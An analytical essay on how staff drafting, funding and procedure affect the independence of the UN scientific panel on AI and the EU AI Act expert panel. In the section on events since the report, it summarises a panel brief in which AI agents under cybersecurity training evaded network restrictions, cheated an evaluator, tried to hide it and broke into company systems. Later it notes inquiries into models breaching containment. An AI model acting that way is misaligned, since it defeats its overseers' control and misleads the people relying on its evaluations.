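More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, about 65 for every seat. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, one for each seat, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The UN's published criteria include expertise, a mixture of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. In its description of the process, the UN does not say who read the applications. Officials presumably did most of the sifting, and if so, they may have affected the panel's conclusions more by sifting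 than anyone could by drafting.

Several governments raised the issue of independence when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. Britain said the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and rigour, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Ukraine was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Oweke counts four panel members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

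The members are 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two from any country. Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa of the Philippines, is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* specified that the work was unpaid and that members would serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", members promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

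Most of these members are specialists in AI or a related field, unlike the generals and former ministers on the High-level Panel. But their report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to children's safety, so dividing the work evenly would leave fewer than six members for each. A computer scientist who can spot a mistake about training methods may have to trust the pages on labour markets. On any one subject, most of the panel is probably like the uninformed members in Crawford and Sobel's model.

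The members' terms also all end on 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. Unless the General Assembly reappoints some of them, the next panel will have no returning members, and the staff would be the only people still there who remember how the first panel worked. Staff at the Dutch Health Council, where most committees dissolve, are in the same position.

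### Three months to write a report

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026. They had to finish their *Preliminary Report* before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. The *Preliminary Report* describes a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings over three months. That is almost five online meetings a week, so many of them probably involved smaller groups. According to Oweke, an assessment by the IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity usually takes three years.

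A fixed date worsens the consequences of rejecting a draft. If the members had rejected the draft in June, governments would have met in Geneva without the report that the panel existed to give them. The panel made the draft easier to accept by calling the report preliminary and promising to update it during the year.

The panel seems to have used a demanding test for individual findings. Ressa told reporters that it took a cautious approach and required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This rule limits what drafters can include, but someone has to judge whether a consensus exists, and the panel did not publish a threshold. Whoever makes that judgement can leave out a finding for lack of consensus without arguing that it is wrong.

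The panel's account of the process mentions no outside review before publication and presents the report as a basis for consulting external experts afterwards. The staff therefore had no reviewers' comments to sort, and so lost one of their usual sources of influence. The report also lacked a check by the people most likely to notice mistakes outside the members' own fields.

The haste shows in the reference list, which has nearly 400 entries. Numbers 341 and 350 are the same paper on machine translation in health care. Two other entries, with different authors and titles, give the same web address, so at least one address must be wrong. The disclaimer describes the members' agreement with the report as "broad, but not unilateral", where the intended word was surely "unanimous". None of these errors affects a finding, but editing staff are there to catch them. If nobody had time to correct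 the disclaimer, probably few of the sources were checked either.

### Twenty-one staff

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists its secretariat by task.

| Task | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Amandeep Singh Gill, head of ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting support | 3 | United Nations University |
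| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN's industrial development agency (1), the Department of Peace Operations (1) |

Nine of the 21 work for the office that, according to Oweke, governments did not want to give the job to. Judging by their titles, none of the nine helps write the report. The three drafters, Jiaee Cheong, Kevin Kohler and Max Springer, are at the United Nations University, a research institution whose charter grants it academic freedom. Kohler is presumably the Kevin Kohler whom the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thanked for comments on its white paper. If so, at least one drafter had thought about how such a panel should work before it existed.

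The panel does not explain what the nine rapporteurs did. A rapporteur normally takes notes at a meeting and writes up what people agreed. If these rapporteurs summarised the online meetings, members who had missed a meeting, and perhaps the drafters, relied on their summary of it. A summary can turn a passing remark into a decision or leave out an objection, often unintentionally.

The rapporteurs' employers also have interests in the subject. UNESCO, for example, would like governments to use its own Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Critics of the report complain that it pays too little attention to existing instruments, including the UNESCO recommendation. If UNESCO's three rapporteurs did promote the recommendation, as Oweke's description of UN bodies competing for mandates would suggest, they appear to have had little success.

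The staff list may not cover everyone who helped. Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, announced that several members of its community had contributed to the report, but the list includes nobody from Mila. The institute may have meant other panel members with ties to it, or assistants who helped Bengio with his share of the work. Only members with a laboratory or an institute can call on such help, much as at the IPCC.

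### Whom the drafters answer to

The footnote to the staff list covers only the three drafters at the United Nations University. "To ensure scientific independence", it requires them to report to the panel on the "substantive content/language of written outputs" and to the university on administrative matters. They must also follow the timelines and coordination requirements of Gill's secretariat and share what they produce with it.

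Suppose an ODET official thinks a draft sentence about the concentration of computing power will annoy two important governments. Under the footnote, he cannot order a drafter to soften it. The drafter can reply that the panel decides the wording, and point to a published rule. To get the change, the official has to persuade the panel's members. An ordinary UN employee whose superior asked for a softer sentence would have much weaker grounds to refuse.

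The protection is weaker where administrative decisions affect the text. The footnote does not specify who decides whether to renew a drafter's contract, but contracts are usually an administrative matter. A drafter who wants to keep her job may avoid displeasing whoever decides on renewal, even if they never mention the report. The secretariat can also affect the text through deadlines, since bringing one forward by a week leaves members a week less to rewrite passages. At UNSCEAR, which has a similar split, staffing problems delayed the committee's scientific work.

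Sharing drafts with the secretariat also lets officials see the text while it can still change. They need to see it at some point, if only to arrange translation and printing, and the UN published the executive summary in its six official languages on a tight schedule. But an official who has read a draft can comment on it informally, and the footnote does not require anyone to record such comments.

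The footnote also does not specify whose instructions a drafter should follow when the Panel's 40 members disagree about wording. The co-chairs probably decide in practice, but when several members send conflicting comments shortly before a deadline, the drafter will often have to find the compromise herself.

The arrangement mainly protects the panel from UN officials and gives members little protection from their own drafters, who still choose which study to put first and which qualification to drop. The footnote also leaves out the nine rapporteurs, who presumably continued to answer to their agencies.

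### Who wrote the text?

The panel takes responsibility for the report, describing it as "authored by" the panel and saying that it exercised full discretion over the content. The phrase "editing and drafting support" could mean correcting the grammar of chapters that members had written, or writing whole chapters from members' notes. No public evidence so far shows who wrote which passage.

The available time is consistent with either possibility. If each member attended 15 of the online meetings, at an hour and a half each, and the three-day plenary, that would be a little over one working week per member, or about 46 weeks for all 40. Three drafters working full-time for 13 weeks would have had 39 weeks between them. These totals are much closer than at the Health Council, where the staff had several times as much time for a report as the whole committee spent in meetings. Members may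 also have written a good deal between meetings. But each drafter would have had about eleven times as long as each member spent in meetings, and three people can produce a consistent text more easily than 40.

One run of entries in the reference list cites material about AI models by developers in China, France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. Each of these countries has a national on the panel. The Russian entries are two posts in Russian on a technology blogging site. Members may have asked for their countries' models to appear, or a drafter or rapporteur may have looked for examples from every region because the panel is supposed to be inclusive. The list also repeats a paper on machine translation, which suggests that different people supplied different parts of the text and that nobody fully merged them.

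The panel could settle most questions about who did what by publishing the successive drafts, or just a note for each section naming the members who led it and describing what the staff did. The IPCC lists authors by chapter, but the AI panel lists all 40 names together at the front, so a reader with a question about a finding on agriculture does not know which member to ask.

### Who pays

The resolution relied on existing UN resources, but these were not enough. The secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for financial and in-kind contributions, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. The Omidyar fund is part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The list of donors does not include the amounts or what each contribution paid for, so readers cannot tell whether a donor paid the drafters' salaries.

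Two members of the secretariat work on fundraising and logistics. Even if they do no work on the report, the secretariat has a reason to want a text that donors will like, because it has to raise money. Its coordinator oversees both the fundraising and the timetable for the drafts. WHO departments that take a donor's money to write a guideline face this problem more directly, because the donor can choose the subject.

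In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, published on 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such ties are a reason for fuller disclosure, but they do not show that a donor changed a finding. The panel had strongly criticised one AI company, OpenAI, four days before the article appeared.

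The United Nations requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. The public has not seen these declarations. The UN's description does not mention a similar requirement for the secretariat's staff, who may be subject to the ordinary rules for UN employees.

### The call for a firewall

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had failed to establish the panel's independence. They objected that the panel expects the public to trust it because its members are scientists, whereas climate scientists had to earn trust by opening up their procedures. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity.

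They made five proposals. Under the first three, the panel would publish its method for weighing evidence and reaching conclusions, release summaries of its meetings and its responses to outside experts, and present disagreements instead of smoothing them over. Under the fourth, the UN and its member states would publish each panel member's interests and the amounts and conditions of donations, and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside. Under the fifth, the UN and its member states would pay for the panel from a common pool, so that no government's money goes to a particular product, and create "a clear firewall" between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. They proposed the firewall because ODET has a policy mandate of its own.

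Tucker and colleagues overlook some of what the panel had already published. They write that neither the report nor the related documents address independence from industry or states, but the report has a short section on members' promise not to take instructions. They also do not mention the footnote on the drafting staff, which provides a partial firewall. However, outsiders have no way to check whether people follow these written rules.

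Dignum was a member of the Advisory Body, as the article discloses, so she knows how the UN runs this kind of group. She also helped to propose the panel she was criticising. The website Tech Policy Press published the article although it has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the panel's donors.

Their strongest point about the content is that the report does not show which passages, if any, members of the 40-person UN panel objected to. The panel describes its mandate as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, and experts on AI disagree sharply about how fast it will advance and how dangerous it is. Yet readers learn only that the report represents a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point. The interim International AI Safety Report printed the objections of Ireland's nominee, even though one person was in charge of the text.

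Tucker and colleagues also think the report gives too much prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The contents page only partly supports this, since at least four of the eight main findings concern unequal access to AI, human rights or the erosion of a shared sense of reality. If they are right, the influence came from prominent members and not from the staff. Publishing how the panel chose and ranked its topics might help address that, but a firewall around the secretariat would not.

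They also point out that the panel warns against relying on AI companies' assessments of their own systems, while many of its claims about capabilities rest on evidence from those companies or people close to them. A reader cannot tell whether that evidence was chosen by a member who works in the industry, a member who does not, or a drafter who had three days to find a figure.

### Since the report

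The panel does not appear to have replied directly to Tucker and colleagues. In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) repeated the UN's position that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that the panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This answers one of their questions, whether governments would review the text line by line as they do at the IPCC, but does not address their call for a firewall. The press release describes the secretariat as coordinated by ODET with people from ITU and UNESCO, and refers to everyone else, including the drafters at the United Nations University, only as "other system-wide capacities".

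The press release announced the panel's first thematic brief, a shorter paper on a single issue. The brief concerns AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work between May and July 2026. The agents got around restrictions on their network access, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel published the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. Oweke notes that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

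The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a text released before formal editing. The panel promises to post later versions at the same address and keep the earlier ones available, so readers will be able to see what changed. Outsiders could not do this with the glyphosate monograph until a lawsuit exposed the draft. However, readers will not see the changes that members and staff made before 21 September, or who made the later ones.

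Staff may have more freedom in writing the publicity than in writing the brief. The press release lists two ODET employees as contacts. It states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" without attributing the claim to any panel member. By contrast, the panel's page about the brief explains that the brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when it might happen. Most journalists will read the press release first. Panel members may have approved every word, but the release prints one sentence of a member's quotation twice, which suggests that nobody read the final version very closely.

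Guterres also helped launch the July report. According to a UN transcript, he opened the press conference, and Bengio and Ressa joined by video link. The report is supposed to inform policy without recommending any, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the UN's views. Guterres was free to make recommendations, and he told governments not to wait before agreeing on common rules. Someone who saw only the news coverage could easily mistake his call for the panel's advice.

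By early December 2026 the panel did not seem to have published rules of procedure or announced any change in its drafting staff. Its first full annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. That gives it about ten months instead of three, which is long enough to send a draft to outside reviewers. If it does so, it would have to decide who sorts their comments.

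## Is drafting by staff legitimate for panels on frontier AI?

Even if the UN panel's three drafters wrote most of its first report, the 40 members might still have been right to sign it. People disagree about what makes a report legitimate. Some would ask whether the members could change the text. Others care more about who wrote it, whether governments took part, or who employs the staff.

Staff drafting is defensible for a panel on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) if a member who knows the subject takes charge of each chapter and readers can see what the staff did. The UN panel has not shown that it puts such a member in charge of each chapter, and readers can see only part of what its staff did.

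### Members who can change anything

Ministers sign laws that officials drafted, and judges in some countries sign opinions their clerks drafted. These count as theirs because they could have refused to sign and have to defend the result. By the same reasoning, a panel's report belongs to its members as long as they can change any sentence and answer for the whole report.

This argument is stronger for frontier AI because part-time authors struggle to keep up with the field. The UN panel had three months for its first report, and the International AI Safety Report found even a yearly edition too slow. A panel member with five free days could write a few pages, or she could read the whole draft closely and challenge its weakest passages. Reviewing the draft is probably the better use of a distinguished scientist's time, and it gives her a say in chapters she would never have written.

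But members who don't have time to write may also not have time to check what staff have written. This defence therefore depends on when members received each draft and how much of it they changed. Panels rarely publish either fact, though doing so would take almost no effort.

### Members who write

The opposing view is that nobody can fully separate judging the evidence from writing about it. A scientist who drafts a paragraph on whether safety tests predict how AI behaves after release has to decide which tests count and how confident to sound. Someone who edits the paragraph later starts from those decisions and may not notice them. The UN also chose its panel's members to represent many regions and disciplines. If three people at one university write the text, that variety can affect it only through comments.

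A member's signature is poor evidence that they made these judgements. For example, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper on how to organise such assessments, has 24 authors and includes a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

Medical journals have long dealt with hidden writers because drug companies sometimes paid people to draft articles that appeared under doctors' names. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, writing assistance alone does not make someone an author, but the article should acknowledge it. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* describes a stricter practice at some journals. These journals list a medical writer as an author if she responded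 to the reviewers or wrote the first draft, which they consider "the intellectual framework for all future revisions". Other journals name her in the acknowledgements and disclose who paid her.

Both practices require disclosing who did the writing. The UN panel's list of staff is close to a journal's acknowledgements, but it does not show whether a donor paid the drafters.

But the same rules do not require every author to write. An author of a medical article must contribute substantially to its conception or to the data and their analysis, draft it or revise it critically, approve the final version, and accept accountability for the work. A panel member could meet a similar standard without writing a first draft by shaping the outline, revising the draft thoroughly and answering for the result, but attending two meetings and approving the text would not be enough.

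Requiring every member to write could also make the panel less representative in practice. Scientists usually take longer to write in English if it is not their first language, and members with a laboratory could pass the work to assistants, who would be harder for readers to identify than a panel's named staff.

### Governments at set stages

Governments find it easy to ignore a report they had no part in. They dropped the High-level Panel's proposals on weapons of mass destruction, for example, although the members were eminent and the staff capable. Supporters of government involvement also argue that officials who have debated a text understand it better and are more likely to act on it.

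Pouget and colleagues accept this argument for the broad UN report they wanted, but not for the separate one on advanced AI. Scientists and policymakers would produce the UN report together over several years. Independent scientists would assess advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions. They separate the two because they think a single process cannot be fast, inclusive and independent at the same time. They model the UN report on the IPCC, which critics have accused of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

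In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager (who also worked on the Carnegie paper) and Lall (2025) tried to fit governments into a yearly cycle instead. Under their plan, 15 to 20 experts would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 elected countries could amend a passage only by a two-thirds majority. If all 40 voted, an amendment would need 27 votes, so 14 countries could keep the experts' wording even if the other 26 wanted to change it.

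This would put the drafters in a strong position, because their text would stand unless a large majority agreed on a replacement. But the council would need a two-thirds majority to approve the whole report, so the 14 countries that could protect a sentence could also block publication. Experts who expected a block might soften the draft before the council saw it.

The UN followed neither plan, and governments do not approve its panel's findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and still fail to win governments' support. The dilution does not seem to have happened so far, since critics complained that the panel's first report gave catastrophic risk too much space. It is too early to judge whether the process will win governments' support.

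Governments would be an uneven check on staff. Most of the IPCC's member governments take little part in its decisions, and officials mostly look for sentences that affect their own country. Governments would be most useful at the start, when staff might otherwise set the questions alone. The IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity involves governments in setting the scope and outline of its assessments. A panel working quickly could copy this step in a few weeks without adopting line-by-line approval.

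### Staff with their own employer

Panel members can't correct an omission they don't know about, so their right to amend the text does not help if a drafter leaves out a finding because it would annoy her employer. Some people therefore think what matters most is who can renew her contract, cut her budget or give her other work. The UN panel's double reporting line only partly solves this problem. A separate employer with its own guaranteed funding would protect drafters better.

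The European Commission's advice on ethics offers one way to divide the work. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, a separate body called SAEGE gathers and analyses knowledge, while a secretariat coordinates the process and deals with policymakers. A group of experts then considers the material and makes recommendations. The secretariat still helps to define what the advice should cover, so staff and experts are not fully separated at the stage where staff can have the most effect.

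A panel can also lose expertise by being independent. Pouget and colleagues called the UK AI Safety Institute's knowledgeable secretariat "a significant boon" to the safety report, and thought the UN would struggle to match it. The institute knew the subject well because its job was testing advanced AI, but that job also gave it a stake in the report's conclusions.

Morse and colleagues wanted to give such organisations a larger role. Four working groups would each have a vice-chair from an institution, such as UNESCO for AI's effects on society or the UK institute for its capabilities and risks. Individual experts might leave after one term, but the institution would retain knowledge of how the last report was produced. This is a sensible way to preserve experience, but a vice-chair from UNESCO could promote UNESCO's own recommendation on AI more easily than a note-taker could.

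Staff employed separately from the panel's host still have their own opinions. Stephen Stedman came to the High-level Panel from a university, and he still had his own goal on biological security. A drafter whom nobody can dismiss may be freer to pursue such a goal. Separate employment is useful mainly where the host has an interest in the findings, and panel members still need to check the text.

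### Fair procedure and its limits

Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) offers a way to relate these arguments. Political scientists had mostly judged the EU by "input", meaning citizens' participation, and "output", meaning how well its policies worked. Schmidt added "throughput", the quality of the process in between, which she judges by whether it is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation. For an expert panel, the choice of members and the role of governments are roughly input, staff drafting is part of throughput, and the accuracy and usefulness of the report are output.

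Schmidt argues that good results may make up for low participation, and high participation for poor results, but that good procedure makes up for neither. Even so, bad procedure casts doubt on everything else. In the glyphosate review, for example, nobody would say who had changed the draft, so critics could question even the changes the cancer agency could defend.

Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, define accountability as giving information, having others discuss it and facing possible sanctions. Publishing the names of the UN panel's drafters meets only the first part. Schmidt and Wood also warn that the criteria for throughput legitimacy can conflict, so nobody should treat them as a checklist. For instance, publishing every draft would make a panel more transparent but might make its members less frank.

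The main objection is that a panel can follow a fair procedure and still produce a poor assessment. *The limits of proceduralism* (Steffek, 2019) links the popularity of Schmidt's idea to a wider preoccupation with procedure in political science. Schmidt and Wood largely accept the theoretical criticism, but still find the idea useful for spotting faults in institutions and suggesting reforms. The objection applies to expert panels too, since the IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers got through outside review.

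Procedure matters most to readers who can't check the science themselves, which includes most governments. But panels on frontier AI can test some of their findings sooner than climate scientists can test theirs. OpenAI's o3 results, for example, soon showed that many experts had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Each year, a panel could publish which of its earlier findings had held up. If one drafting team's chapters repeatedly proved too alarming or too reassuring, members would have a reason to change the team or correct for its leaning.

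### The European Union's panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a panel that advises an office that also helps to run it. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June. Their secretariat comes from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI and receives the panel's advice, and from the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

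The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from delegating their responsibilities. For each task, the Commission consults the chair and may appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from among the members, so a small team of named experts does the work. Members may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and the secretariat must publish their CVs and declarations of interest.

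These rules should satisfy people who think members must write. They would worry anyone who cares more about whom the staff answer to, because the regulator has several ways to steer the panel:

- The panel can adopt rules of procedure only if the secretariat proposes them and agrees to them.
- Those rules must cover voting, including by a "silence procedure", in which a text usually passes unless someone objects by a deadline.
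- The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, but not for work that members start themselves.

The payment rule matters because members can decide on their own initiative to start work on a "qualified alert", the panel's most powerful product. A qualified alert is a formal warning that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". One sign of systemic risk is training the model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

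An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, or at least 31 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, starting only once it has all the information it wants. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The regulation requires the office to explain why it refuses a panel's request for company information, but not why it closes an alert. An alert could embarrass the office, which is also the panel's secretariat, by suggesting that it had missed a danger. Members would then be doing unpaid work that the office might not welcome.

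Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before the Commission gained full powers to investigate. The panel started late and could not send alerts for the first ten months of that year because it had no members.

The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. By its next meeting, on 23 November, it had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Mondaq's *The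 European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests are legally binding and that a company can be fined for a misleading answer. The UN panel and the safety report's writers have no comparable power.

But the requests came from the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell which questions the panel suggested or whether the office left any out. The Commission also invited members to propose future topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Its account of the November meeting mentions no alert so far.

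This arrangement suits a panel whose job is to help a regulator ask better questions quickly. It would suit the UN panel or the safety report less well, because readers expect them to judge whether regulators are doing enough.

### Evidence held by companies, and few people to judge it

Climate scientists can usually examine the data behind a disputed finding, but much of the latest evidence on frontier AI belongs to the companies under assessment. This evidence includes the results of their own tests and records of how people use their systems. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that the safety report's first version relied on published sources and had no way to use confidential data. They suggested that a trusted intermediary, such as a public body or a non-profit organisation, collect company data and remove sensitive details. The intermediary's staff would then decide what a panel's drafters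 could see, so they would need as much scrutiny as the drafters.

The EU panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of its members (20 of 60) authorise the request. But only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see what the company sends, so the other 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the evidence for it. Even specialists would then have to rely on colleagues, much as generalists rely on research staff.

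Medical journals have stricter standards for access to data. Under rules that ICMJE (2026) added in January, all authors should be able to review the data behind a study, and when academics work with a company, at least one of the academics should have had access to the original data. The EU panel can meet the second requirement but not the first, because only three of its members have access. Trade secrets and security may justify this restriction, but those three members should then tell the others how strong the evidence is and what it leaves open.

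Even when the law requires companies to disclose information, they provide only their own account. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Part-time panel members can't run such tests themselves, so a panel on frontier AI needs technically strong staff, although members would also find such staff harder to overrule.

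Relying on outside measurements could leave drafters less discretion. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, former research lead of the UN's Advisory Body, proposed in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory) that observatories such as those at the OECD and UNESCO could track AI risk in many countries with a fixed set of measures. If the measures stayed the same each year, a drafter could not easily pick figures to suit an argument. But measures of AI go out of date quickly, and someone would have to decide when to replace them.

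The pool of specialists is also small. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and is on the European Commission's list of EU panel members. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the EU panel's members nominated as chair, co-wrote the Carnegie paper. So did Kwan Yee Ng, who helped write the 2026 safety report. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported that another EU panel member, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, was the new Lead Scientific Adviser. The AI Office has a post with that title, so he may be an adviser inside the regulator that his panel is supposed to alert.

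None of this is improper in itself, and these people know the subject. But agreement between two reports is weaker evidence if the same people worked on both. Reviewers with no connection to the writers are also harder to find.

Excluding people with ties to industry shrinks the pool further. Morse and colleagues would bar people who currently work for companies or governments from the main committee, but allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group of 15 to 20. Former employees could serve on either. These rules cover the experts but not their staff. A young researcher who drafts for a panel may hope to work next for one of the companies it assesses, which can probably pay her far more than the panel.

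### Which safeguards are worth the cost?

Putting a specialist member in charge of each chapter is probably a panel's most cost-effective protection. That member would help plan the chapter, read the main sources and answer questions about it after publication. Just having specialists on the panel is not enough. The High-level Panel's two physicians let the mistake about ricin through, perhaps because nobody was assigned to check that paragraph.

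The UN panel's first report covered seven domains, so assigning two members to each would take only 14 of the panel's 40 members. Morse and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement, in which some seats are reserved for subject experts and generalists write the combined report. A specialist might favour her own school of thought, and the other members might defer to her. Choosing a second member who disagrees with her would help, though in a small field such a person may be hard to find.

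Naming the drafters of each chapter takes almost no effort. Morse and colleagues used a footnote to identify Julia Morse as the person who contributed most to their paper. The UN panel names its drafters but not the chapters they worked on, so a reader who knows a drafter's background can't tell which chapters it might have affected. But naming drafters exposes them to lawyers like Monsanto's, and a junior drafter on a short contract would have less protection than a professor. The panel should therefore make clear that its members are responsible for the text, and pay for a drafter's legal defence if she needs one.

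Requiring staff to declare their interests would also take little effort. The EU regulation requires declarations from panel members but has no equivalent rule for the secretariat, whose staff presumably follow the ordinary rules for EU officials. A declaration would show whether a drafter owned shares in an AI company or had a grant from one of the panel's donors. It would show much less about her beliefs, which may well matter more among people who chose to work on AI risk. Listing past employers and published opinions would give readers some idea of her views. Staff who only book rooms and flights could make their declarations privately.

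Recorded dissent helps members who know they disagree, but it does not help with omissions that nobody noticed. João Clemente Baena Soares could have used recorded dissent when the High-level Panel's report left out his objections on nuclear fuel. Morse and colleagues propose that experts include every credible position in the text. They would also allow footnotes from countries and from councils representing industry and civil society, but a council could add one only if all its members agreed. This condition would exclude a lone company or charity with an unpopular warning. Recording dissent costs little money, though members might threaten to dissent to win concessions.

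A second draft by another team could reveal such omissions. If two teams worked separately on the same question and reached the same finding, the choice of drafter probably made little difference. If they disagreed, members would see a choice that they could not see from a single draft, though they would still have to work out whether one team had made a mistake or the evidence supported both readings.

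This safeguard also takes the most work. For the UN panel's first report, a second team of three would have needed another 39 weeks of work in total, and members would have had twice as much to read. Because the field is so small, the two teams might also share colleagues and assumptions. A panel could reduce the work by asking for second drafts of only the main findings in its summary, or of the chapter its members dispute most.

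AI could produce an alternative to the staff's draft in minutes, but the strongest models come from companies that a panel on frontier AI has to assess. If the staff had used the same model for their first draft, both versions might also leave out the same things. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added a section on the use of AI in publishing to its rules in January 2026. A panel that used AI to write an alternative draft would need to disclose which model it used, and should not let a model draft findings about the company that made it.
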